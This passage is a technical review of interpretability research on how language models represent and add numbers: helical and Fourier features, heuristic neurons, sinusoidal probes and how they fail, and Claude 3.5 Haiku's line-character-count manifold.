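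The same division shows up in single neurons. GPT-J can still complete 80% of the sums it normally gets right when all but about 1% of its MLP neurons are held at their average values. The inputs to the remaining neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these inputs with fitted combinations of a straight line and cosines, the model kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with the real inputs. The fits rely mostly on a and b before layer 19, and mostly on a + b from then on.

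The researchers could not isolate the step that multiplies the cosines and sines. Their evidence covers only the inputs and outputs of the middle MLPs, so the identities above are a hypothesis about the computation in between. Even a one-layer network can add on circles differently, using the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the halfway angle given by vector addition and then converts it into the answer.

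The case is also weaker for Llama. Its activations for a and b fit the helix well, but the helix for a + b affects the model's answers less than it does in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's MLPs, which include a multiplication step, let it use other methods as well.

### Adding along a line

GPT-J could in principle add without circles, by adding positions along its straight axis. To test how accurate this would be, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the first 50 principal components of the activations for 0 to 99 after the first layer and fitted a line with an R² of 0.997. They then added the points for a and b on this line and counted the result as right if it was closest to the point for a + b. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

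The result agrees with the typical error of 1.6 calculated earlier for this R². For a sum of two numbers, the error grows to about 2.2, and rounding would give the right answer about 18% of the time. The test covers only one line from one layer, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call it preliminary. But it shows why a nearly perfect linear probe wouldn't explain how GPT-J adds. They suggest that the circles work like an error-correcting code.

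GPT-J's mistakes give some further evidence. When it gets a sum wrong, its answer is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the readout. GPT-J's logits have a strong wave of period 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The logits also tend to fall as the numbers grow, which favours the lower of the two. Failing to carry doesn't explain the low answers, because they aren't especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more.

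Zhou and colleagues had found similar errors in other models. Of the wrong answers, 93% from GPT-J and 73% from Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, were off by a multiple of 10. The figure was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they took this as a sign that closed models use Fourier features too. The inference is fairly weak, because someone who adds digit by digit on paper and slips in the tens column makes the same mistake.

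Models make different errors when the numbers are long. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on adding numbers of around ten digits, where models tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry signal across the boundary between two digits. The Clock algorithm can't do these sums alone because the numbers span several tokens. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split even two-digit numbers into separate digits, so they need another method to combine the digits.

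### A collection of heuristics

A few months before the helix paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. The paper studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLPs are enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others respond to an even number or a particular remainder. Each raises the logits of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer ends up with the highest logit because many neurons raise it. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

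They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types, and tested each type by switching off all its neurons. On problems that matched the type's pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems. The problems that the model gets wrong matched more heuristic neurons than the problems it gets right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

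The two accounts overlap. Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that fires when the answer is even as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it responds to the circle of period 2. Similarly, a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 could be responding to the straight axis and the slow circle. Switching off such neurons would impair the model's addition under either account, so the knockout experiments can't distinguish between them.

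The disagreement is about whether the neurons share an intermediate result. GPT-J has something like an algorithm if it first builds a helix for a + b that later neurons all read from, but not if each neuron goes from the two inputs to a set of plausible answers in its own way. Finding a helix for a + b at the last token doesn't settle this, because unrelated heuristics could also produce one if the output directions for the number tokens lie on a helix. Better evidence for the Clock account is that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 affect the answer mostly through later layers and have hardly any direct effect on the output.

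The heuristics account is better supported for Llama than for GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B have patterns unlike any they saw in GPT-J.

### One addition mechanism for numbers, months, days and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) filled in much of the missing detail for Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time, such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama answers that question by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then turning 14 into February. Although language models represent months and weekdays on circles of their own, Llama does not find the answer by moving six steps around the circle of months.

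To locate the addition, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace where swapping part of the activation between two prompts changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, swaps of either the starting point or the number of steps work more than 95% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. After that MLP, they work much less often, while swaps of the answer succeed almost every time. This MLP therefore appears to do most of the addition.

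They then swapped activations between different tasks. Inserting the part that holds the answer to 6 + 8 into a question about months made Llama answer "February". In the other direction, inserting the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made it answer 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting those where it answered 114. The numbers 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle because all the periods divide 100, and questions about months don't require the hundreds.

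The swaps also separate 9 from 21, which both stand for September and would be the same point if Llama were working on a circle of twelve months. When Llama named the wrong month, swapping its activation into a sum still revealed the right total in 63% of cases. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, such as 30 into June for "twenty months after October".

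On questions with up to 24 months to add, Llama was always right when the total was 12 or less, but right only 55% of the time when it was higher. If Llama added by rotating around the circle of months, going past December should not make it less accurate. The circle for the final answer becomes visible at the last token only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama converts the total into a month.

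The addition itself uses the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark described, with two more periods. Feucht and colleagues fitted linear maps from the last token's activation to the sine and cosine of the sum, for every period from 1 to 150. The maps worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The result supports the period of 100, which they did not assume in advance.

They also found that just 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of that MLP, write strongly into the subspace for the sum. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead lowered it only to 86%. The questions about months, weekdays and hours rely on subsets of the same 28 neurons, plus one extra neuron for hours.

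The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period. Within a group, each neuron writes its own fixed direction in the plane of that period's circle, and the sum of these directions points to the correct remainder. Two neurons handle parity. Without them, Llama's probability spreads to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as one would expect if the circle of period 2 only refines an estimate from the circles with longer periods.

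This bears on the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two quantities from the activation and multiplies them. On the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a quantity that depends on the starting point by one that depends on the number of steps, which is the kind of operation the cosine identity requires. On ordinary sums, however, both quantities depend on both numbers, so the products are harder to interpret.

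For Llama at least, these neurons partly settle the argument about heuristics. Together they compute remainders that later layers use for several different tasks, which is closer to an algorithm than to a set of unrelated rules. Each neuron on its own still looks like a heuristic. One, for example, fires only when an even number and an odd number are added.

The steering experiments are less convincing. Feucht and colleagues set the angles on the circles to those of a different total, and Llama's answers changed to the matching month, day or hour. The transfer is impressive because the maps they used came from ordinary addition. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and they acknowledge that these features alone may not fully override the model's later computation.

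Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the same research for a wider audience, so it isn't independent confirmation. In its example of how the "addition module" would handle 6 + 8, the answer, 14, is at 0 on the circle of period 2, 4 on the circle of period 5 and 4 on the circle of period 10. The conclusion treats the steering as proof that the network computes with these circles, but a footnote about the enlarged circles calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

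### Ribbons, tori and shapes that belong to another quantity

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the shape more strictly in the same three models as the helix paper. They examined the activation on the equals sign in two-digit addition and multiplication. For each of 108 quantities, such as the sum, its last digit or the carry, they tested whether the activation contains it, what shape it forms, whether that shape belongs to this quantity or a related one, and whether the answer depends on it. They repeated this at five layers of each model and with three ways of preparing the activations.

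To choose a shape, they compared how well six candidates explained the activations, with a penalty for unneeded flexibility. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes as the number grows, came first in 1,208 of 1,457 cases. A torus, which combines two circles of different periods, came first in 230. The plain helix came first in two cases and the plain circle in four.

This revises the helix account less than it might appear from the numbers, and Kumar and colleagues call it a refinement. Their plain helix has a single circle, so they did not compare the ribbon with the generalized helix, which has four. They also examined only the equals sign, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helices for a and b on the tokens for those numbers. Still, the results suggest that adding a straight axis to a circle of constant size leaves out part of the structure at the point where the model answers.

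The quantities in a sum depend on each other, so a shape found for one can come from another. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues listed the related quantities in advance, removed their directions from the activations, and fitted the shapes again. They attributed a shape to a quantity only if the shape's advantage over a smooth curve grew after the removal, which happened in only 19% of 1,330 cases.

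That is a demanding test, and some of the results follow from arithmetic alone. The last digit of a product depends only on the product of the two last digits, so its centroids are averages of the centroids for that smaller product. Removing the directions of the smaller product therefore removes them too. None of the answer digits or carries passed, while the sum and the numbers being added or multiplied sometimes did. Shapes that failed were no less useful to the model, since changing the activation along their directions had a clear effect on the answer in 42% of cases, compared with 41% for shapes that passed.

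Kumar and colleagues also measured how much of a probe's effect comes from the shape. When they replaced the part of the activation in the probe's subspace with its average, accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points. Replacing only the part along the directions of the fitted shape, at most five of them, lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, 61% as much. For addition, this share was 70% in GPT-J, 43% in Pythia and 32% in Llama. The low figure for Llama agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's weaker results for that model. Both this figure and the enlarged circles that Feucht and colleagues needed for steering suggest that Llama's later layers also use information outside the fitted curve.

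## Reading exact numbers: where linear probes fail and sinusoidal probes succeed

A model needs exact numbers to add correctly, but early attempts to read numbers from language models recovered only approximate ones. A year before the helix paper, Zhu, Dai and Sui (*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, January 2024) gave 9,000 addition questions to LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B and fitted linear value probes at every layer. Because the numbers had two to ten digits, the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number instead of the number itself.

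At every layer, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them. This can easily happen when numbers vary so widely in size. With this spread, an R² of 0.999 on the logarithm would still leave a typical error of about 20%, and only about 4% of predictions would be within 1%.

Zhu and colleagues saw two possible reasons. The models might use a non-linear code, or they might not store numbers precisely. To check for a non-linear code, they trained probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, which did no better than the linear ones. They concluded that the models encode numbers linearly, "or at least near-linearly", which left open the possibility of a code like the floating-point format that computers use.

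This comparison is a weak test for circles. Both kinds of probe were trained to minimize the squared error of the logarithm, and the last digits of a number hardly affect its logarithm. Changing 5,678 to 5,679 moves it by 0.00025, while the logarithms in the data have a standard deviation of about 8.6. Reading the last digit from a circle would therefore barely reduce a flexible probe's training error, even if the circle existed.

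Some of their interventions on Mistral already suggested a finer structure. Mistral splits 5678 into four tokens, and the probe can read the whole number from the last one. When they replaced the activation on that token at layer 8 with the one from 9999, the answer to 5678 + 1234 rose from 6912 to 6913, as if only the last digit had changed. The whole value was readable from that token, but the model used only the last digit in the addition. They also added the probe's direction to the activations at layers 14 to 19. They counted this as a success if the answer grew, which it did in 73% of cases, but they had little control over how much it grew. For example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515.

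### One embedding for each number

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues argued in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (June 2025) that the imprecision came from the probes. They studied open models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, in which every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token with its own embedding, or starting vector.

Probing embeddings is harder than probing activations from later layers. Those activations vary with the text around the number, so a researcher can collect thousands for 42, but 42 has only one embedding. A classification probe trained on that embedding can memorise it, and there is no second example to test whether it did. If the researcher holds 42 out for testing instead, the probe's row for 42 gets no training. A useful probe therefore has to read numbers it wasn't trained on, which requires an assumption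 about how the numbers are arranged.

Kadlčík and colleagues compared four such assumptions:

| Probe | How it turns an embedding x into a number |
|---|---|
| Linear | rounds a·x + b |
| Log-linear | rounds exp(a·x + b) − 1 |
| Sinusoidal | scores every number using its sines and cosines |
| Binary | scores every number using its binary digits |

The sinusoidal probe gives each candidate number n the score

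score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x)

and outputs the n with the highest score. Here s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies. The learned matrix W_in maps the embedding to 100 coordinates, and the learned matrix W_out maps s(n) to the same 100. The binary probe works the same way, with the binary digits of n in place of s(n).

Suppose the researcher holds out 42 from training. On a circle of period 10, it has the same position as 32 and 52, and on a circle of period 100 it falls between 41 and 43. The probe can learn from those other numbers which directions in the embedding correspond to which positions on the circles. The list s(42) is calculated with trigonometry, so the probe can score 42 without training on any examples of it.

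The sinusoidal probe is still linear in the embedding except for the last step, which picks the highest score. Like the nearest-point readout described earlier, it is a classification probe whose rows must lie on a curve.

Kadlčík and colleagues divided the thousand numbers into 20 groups and tested the probes on each group after training on the others. In most models, the sinusoidal probe read the held-out numbers almost perfectly, and it consistently beat the other three probes. In Llama 3 1B, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. The sinusoidal probe has an advantage because waves fit the embeddings better. Its ability to compute a score for a number it has never seen doesn't explain the advantage, since the binary probe can do that too.

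As controls, they gave the probes random vectors, and then the real embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers. Accuracy was zero both times. The second control helps explain what the probe measures, because shuffling destroys only the regular arrangement that lets a probe predict where 42 should lie from the positions of other numbers. The shuffled embeddings are still all different, so a lookup table could still match each one to its assigned number.

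This result overturned the view that language models learn only rough values from text. Kadlčík and colleagues also say it contradicts the claim of a linear encoding, but it does so only if "linear" means a single straight direction. A helix would account for both papers' findings. Zhu and colleagues also probed activations for numbers of up to ten digits, in models that tokenize them digit by digit, whereas Kadlčík and colleagues probed embeddings of single tokens, which don't show whether those models combine ten digits into a precise value.

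### Misread numbers and wrong sums

If a model relies on the arrangement, it should make more mistakes with numbers that are out of place. Kadlčík and colleagues tested eight models on addition and counted how many wrong sums contained a number that the sinusoidal probe misreads.

| Model | Wrong sums | Share of wrong sums with a misread number |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21% |
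| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | not given |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.0% |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | no errors |

According to the paper's abstract, embedding precision explains "a large portion" of errors, but the shares in the last column should be compared with a baseline. They tend to be higher in models where the probe misreads more numbers, which would also happen if the misreadings were unrelated to the errors.

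For Llama 3 1B, we can calculate the baseline from the four misread numbers. The addition problems used numbers from 1 to 499, so the only misread number that could appear in them was the number 4, which is in about 0.4% of all pairs. It is in 4.6% of the pairs the model added incorrectly, more than ten times the rate expected by chance. In subtraction, where three of the four numbers can appear, they occur in 0.6% of problems and 0.4% of errors. The link between misread numbers and wrong answers in this model is therefore strong for addition and absent for subtraction.

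Kadlčík and colleagues found more direct evidence by intervening on the same model. They froze the probe and adjusted the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 until they fitted the pattern of the other numbers. On sums with one of these four as an input or as the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. On multiplication it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. The model therefore seems to make fewer errors when a number's embedding fits the pattern. But the test covers only four numbers, and their error rate in addition remained far above the model's overall 2.6%, so most of these errors must have another cause.

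### OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe does badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings show little of the wave pattern. The embeddings' principal components look irregular, and their Fourier transform has energy spread over many frequencies instead of a few. Yet the model gets 0.05% of sums wrong, a lower error rate than any of the Llama models or the smaller OLMo 2 models.

The sinusoidal probe detects only sinusoidal structure, so its failure on OLMo 2 32B shows only that this structure is missing or weak where the researcher looked. Concluding that the model doesn't represent the values of numbers would be the same mistake as drawing that conclusion about other models from the failure of linear probes. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the structure in advance.

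They looked only at embeddings, and a model doesn't need orderly embeddings to add. Its first layers could convert each number token into a value in the activation, in whatever form later layers use. If OLMo 2 32B does this, the same probe might succeed a few layers later.

### Numbers in ordinary text

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) probed the layers beyond the embeddings. Hardware limits led them to exclude models with more than 30 billion parameters, so they didn't resolve the question about OLMo 2 32B. In six smaller models from the same three families, the sinusoidal patterns persist through the network.

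They also redesigned the probe. The earlier version can mix its fixed waves freely through W_out, so its rows don't have to follow clean sine waves. The new one assigns a single wave to each coordinate and learns its frequency f, phase φ and amplitude a:

score(n) = Σₖ aₖ sin(fₖn + φₖ) zₖ, with z = W_in h

A penalty on the amplitudes keeps the number of active waves small. The researcher no longer has to supply the frequencies, but still has to assume that the model encodes numbers as waves.

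Most earlier work used bare sums or single tokens. Štefánik and colleagues took activations from about 700,000 passages of recipes, medical codes, legal dates and maths problems, and tested the probes on numbers that hadn't appeared in training. Both sinusoidal probes were right more than 90% of the time in most cases. Most of the scores below 80% came from the first and last layers, where information about a number is spread over many features also used for ordinary words, whereas in the middle layers a few waves hold nearly all of it.

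A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually works on the other middle layers. Štefánik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the residual stream, which carries a number forward whether or not the layers in between use it.

In the same model, probes trained on ordinary passages also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary passages. The waves are present in both cases, or the first probes wouldn't transfer. The second probes probably did poorly because a probe fitted on identical templates also picks up features of the template. This is a reason for caution about the studies in the previous section, which fitted nearly all their maps on short arithmetic prompts.

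Longer numbers take up several tokens, and the last token's activation also holds information about the earlier ones. Štefánik and colleagues tested this on numbers of two to six tokens in BBC news text. From the last token's activation, the probe recovered the preceding token 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

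They compared the sinusoidal probe with TunedLens, a general tool that translates an activation from any layer into a prediction of the model's final output. TunedLens recovered pieces of numbers from at most two tokens back, and then only half the time, although it could sometimes recover ordinary words from five tokens back. From these results alone, a model would appear to lose the earlier parts of a number faster than it loses earlier words. The shape of the representation may not explain the whole difference between the two probes, because TunedLens was trained to predict the model's output, while the sinusoidal probe was trained to recover the earlier pieces.

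The probes can also read the answer to a calculation while the model is still computing it. In 26% of the multiplications that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong, a probe on at least one layer still read the right product. This overstates how useful the probes would be to someone who doesn't know the answer, because they couldn't tell which layer's reading was right. In a causal test on three models, Štefánik and colleagues moved activations towards the pattern for the right answer, which corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. This shows that later layers respond to the pattern, but it isn't a practical way to improve arithmetic, because the researchers supplied the right answer and picked the strength of the change that worked best for each layer.

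The learned frequencies help most when there is very little data. For the days of the week, the probe that uses them has to place the seventh day after seeing only six. It got 6 of 7 days right in all six models, and 11 of 12 months. The older sinusoidal probe got between 3 and 7 days and between 5 and 10 months right. The new probe got only 5 to 8 of the words "one" to "ten" right.

All of the probe's errors on days and months were on the first item, Monday or January. When Štefánik and colleagues reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. The models' activations were the same both times, so the models can't have caused the errors. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the probe's formula handles the value zero poorly.

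### Digits or waves

Levy and Geva describe the same kind of activation as a set of digits, each on its own circle. The circle for the last digit is the same as a wave of period 10. The two accounts differ for the tens digit, because a wave of period 100 moves smoothly between 49 and 50, while a digit circle jumps from 4 to 5.

That difference is smaller than it sounds. A Fourier transform of the tens-digit circle shows that 97% of its variance is a smooth wave of period 100, and most of the rest has periods of about 9 and 11. A smooth wave alone would be enough to read the tens digit. If the probe centres digit 4 on 44.5, the numbers from 40 to 49 map to values between 3.55 and 4.45, which all round to 4. With some noise, such a probe would make mistakes mainly where the tens digit changes, on numbers such as 49 and 50. A probe reading a true digit circle would not be especially error-prone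 there. The high overall accuracy of Levy and Geva's probes therefore doesn't show which description is right, but which numbers they get wrong might.

Other evidence is mixed. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in a single digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model used a number line or a reliable slow wave, differences in the hundreds should be the easiest to detect, so this result favours a digit-by-digit representation. But the first two principal components in an early layer place the numbers in increasing order along two half circles, one for 0 to 99 and one for the rest. This looks more like a smooth curve and resembles the jump at 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark saw in GPT-J.

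To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped one digit's circle at layer 3. This should add 5 to that digit modulo 10, turning 375 into 325. The output was exactly right in 10 to 15% of cases and close in about half. A similar intervention with a linear probe produced the target number less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva had to scale up the flipped part by a factor of 19, and Feucht and colleagues later also had to enlarge the circles to steer the model. Levy and Geva conclude that the digit circles affect the output but may not be the model's only representation of a number.

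The digit probes were trained only on numerals, but at the best layer they also correctly decoded 69% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty". So Llama seems to represent "twenty-two" and "22" in at least partly the same way.

### Where the waves come from

Štefánik and colleagues call the wave pattern almost perfectly universal, partly because the 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings are the same in every model they compared. But they chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement. *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution about shared frequencies, finding that the usual peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. This is presumably because people write round numbers more often.

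*Convergent Evolution* therefore distinguishes whether the Fourier transform of the embeddings has a peak at a given period from whether a linear classification probe can read the remainder modulo that period, such as the last digit for period 10. The peak is necessary for the probe to work, but not sufficient.

A simple example shows why. Suppose the numbers 0 to 999 lie on a line, with 0 to 9 at positions 0 to 9, 10 to 19 at positions 20 to 29, and so on, each block of ten starting 20 after the start of the previous one. The jumps between blocks produce a peak at period 10. But the last digits repeat in every block, and a linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one per digit. It can therefore be right at most 10.9% of the time, barely above chance. The height of the peak depends on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits lie. Reading a digit also requires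 that numbers with the same last digit don't scatter too widely in the directions that separate those averages.

*Convergent Evolution* found this in a real network after training models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. It scored probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer but about 0 on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward past the layer, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

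The training text matters as well. Altering it before training lowered the transformer's score but left the peaks in place:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most one number in view at a time | 45 |
| Only two tokens in view at a time | 41 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

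So the peaks depend only on how often each number appears, while a readable last digit depends on the words and other numbers around each one. The readable structure may also help with arithmetic. When both models were trained further on addition, the one trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on random draws, though the altered text could have harmed the second model in other ways.

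Models trained only on addition have no such text to learn from, and whether they develop readable remainders depends on the task. When nine-digit numbers are split into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1000, so the model has to learn modular addition. With numbers of up to three digits, every answer is a single token and nothing wraps round, which explains why the circular probe failed on that model. The number base matters too. Training on six-digit sums in base 15 made the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 readable, but in base 16 the probes stayed at chance. *Convergent Evolution* attributes the difference to the fact that 15 splits into 3 and 5, which lets the model solve two smaller problems independently, while 16 has no such split.

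In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, linear probes recovered a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. For division by 7, they stayed near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, the largest, where they scored 84. Llama 3.2 1B was one of the models near chance, even though the sinusoidal probe read 99.6% of numbers exactly in that model, and the exact number determines the remainder. To read the remainder for 7 directly, a linear probe needs a wave of period 7 in the embedding, because it can't make one by adding waves of other periods.

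## How Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line

The numbers in the previous sections appear in the text as tokens such as 42. A language model also has to track quantities that aren't written in the text, such as the number of characters in a line, which Gurnee and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The line-breaking task

Source code, email archives, court rulings and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to predict where the lines break. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only token IDs, which don't show how long any word is.

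The paper's main example is a passage with at most 50 characters per line. Its last, unfinished line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the right next token is a line break. In a matching prompt, the atomic number is 50, and the next word, "tin", would bring the line to 46 characters. Haiku breaks the line in the first prompt, with a probability of 0.79, and writes "tin" in the second.

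Neither prompt states the line width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. One of these lines, "After gallium was ruled out due to melting point.", has 49 characters. Adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so this line alone shows that the width is between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how well Haiku uses such bounds.

The model therefore needs to compute how many characters the line already has, how wide the lines are, how many characters remain and how long the next word is. Gurnee and colleagues define the line character count as the number of characters since the last line break, including those in the current token.

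To study this representation, researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose so that each line held as many whole words as fit within k characters, for k = 15, 20, 25, ..., 150. This gives an exact character count for every token, and the same count occurs in texts of many widths. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

### Four ways to read the count

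The linear value probe has an R² of 0.985 on activations after layer 1, the model's second layer. The earlier estimate that it is typically off by about 5 characters assumed evenly spread counts. Small counts are more common in this corpus because every line passes through them, while only wide texts reach the large ones. If there is an equal amount of text at each width, the counts have a standard deviation of about 33, which lowers the estimated error to about 4 characters.

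Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classification probe with one output for each count from 1 to 150. Its root mean squared error, also after layer 1, was 5 characters. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because training a classification probe doesn't directly minimise the squared error, but the value probe seems to read the count about as precisely as a probe that makes no assumption about shape. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the 5-character error to noise in the model's own count, which probably limits both probes. So the value probe loses little accuracy by assuming a straight line, but it doesn't reveal that the line is bent.

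The first signs of a curve came from a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary, related to the sparse autoencoder, that covers several layers at once. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, two of its features were active. One seemed to fire at character counts of 35 to 55 and the other at 45 to 65. The count at "called" is 42, just below the second range, so these ranges are approximate. To find similar features, the researchers averaged every feature's activity at each count, and they found ten whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count.

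Each of the ten features covers a stretch of the line, and neighbouring stretches overlap. The stretches get wider as the count grows, so the features distinguish 10 from 15 better than 110 from 115. Animals' sense of number has the same property. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the features to place cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is at a particular spot.

For most counts, two features are active, sometimes three, and their relative strengths indicate a point between their peaks. Suppose, for illustration, that feature A peaks at 40 and feature B at 55, and that between the peaks A falls like a cosine while B rises like a sine. If A has a strength of 0.8 and B a strength of 0.6, the angle is arctan(0.6/0.8), or 37° out of 90°. That is 41% of the way from A's peak to B's, which gives a count of about 46. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.3 would give the same count with a weaker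 signal. Feature A alone would leave two possible counts, 34 and 46, because it has a strength of 0.8 at both.

As the count rises from 40 to 55, the dictionary's reconstruction from features A and B moves along an arc from A's direction to B's. Ten features can therefore trace one continuous curve through 150 counts.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the curve without using the dictionary. They averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens with the same character count and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components capture 95% of the variance between the averages. In the first three, the averages form a twisting curve much like a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twisting curve. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

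| Reading | What it gives for one activation | What the researchers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value probe | one number | checking that the count is readable |
| Ten dictionary features | ten strengths, two or three of them above zero | finding the quantities the model uses |
| Six-dimensional subspace | six coordinates | changing the count inside the model |
| 150-way classification probe | a probability for each count | analysing the weights of attention heads |

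Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in open models in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026). They point out that centroids, which are averages, can lie neatly on a curve even when individual tokens don't. With an error of 5 characters, the tokens in Haiku must scatter around the curve enough to make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. The 95% also covers only differences between the centroids, so it doesn't measure how much of a whole activation the count takes up.

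The classification probe also gives some support. Although its training treats the 150 counts as unrelated classes, six components account for 82% of the variance of its 150 rows. The rows for neighbouring counts are similar because the activations for those counts are similar.

Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found features with very similar ranges in each, which suggests that the ten features are not an accident of one dictionary. They think the ranges are similar because the start of the line gives the features a fixed point to build from. They also found some duplication. For example, three features respond to character counts of roughly 20 to 45, but one fires at every line width, one responds more to wide lines, and one responds more to tokens close to the end of the line.

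### Changing the count inside the model

Two experiments tested whether the model uses the subspace. In the first, the researchers deleted the top components of the centroids from the activations at one early layer and compared the effect with that of deleting a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the centroid components made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and barely changed them otherwise.

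This kind of deletion can mislead because a model may store other features in the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less likely for the character count, which is active on almost every token and so leaves little room for other features. The result supports them, since deleting the subspace should have hurt the prediction of ordinary words if it also carried much information about, for example, word meanings.

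In the second experiment they replaced one count with another at the end of the aluminum prompt. If μ₄₂ is the centroid for 42 characters and μ_c the centroid for some other count c, the new activation is

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

which leaves everything else about the token in place. They made this change at three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, "also" and "called", keeping the count on "also" six characters lower so that the two agreed. The word "aluminum" and the full stop after it need ten characters, so a model that believes the line is much shorter than 42 should write the word instead of breaking the line. Haiku's prediction did change with the inserted count, and changing only the six coordinates in the subspace was enough.

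The replacement shows that the six dimensions are enough to change the model's decision, but not that all six are needed. It also doesn't show that the bend matters, because swapping centroids along a straight line could have a similar effect. The next section describes better evidence on the bend, from attention heads that rotate the curve to compare the count with the line width.

### Why one direction would be too few

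The earlier calculation with lines and circles showed how a curve can store numbers more precisely than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues give another reason for using a curve, specific to transformers. If the model placed 150 counts along a single ray, with enough space between them to distinguish them despite noise, the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1, and that difference in length would cause problems.

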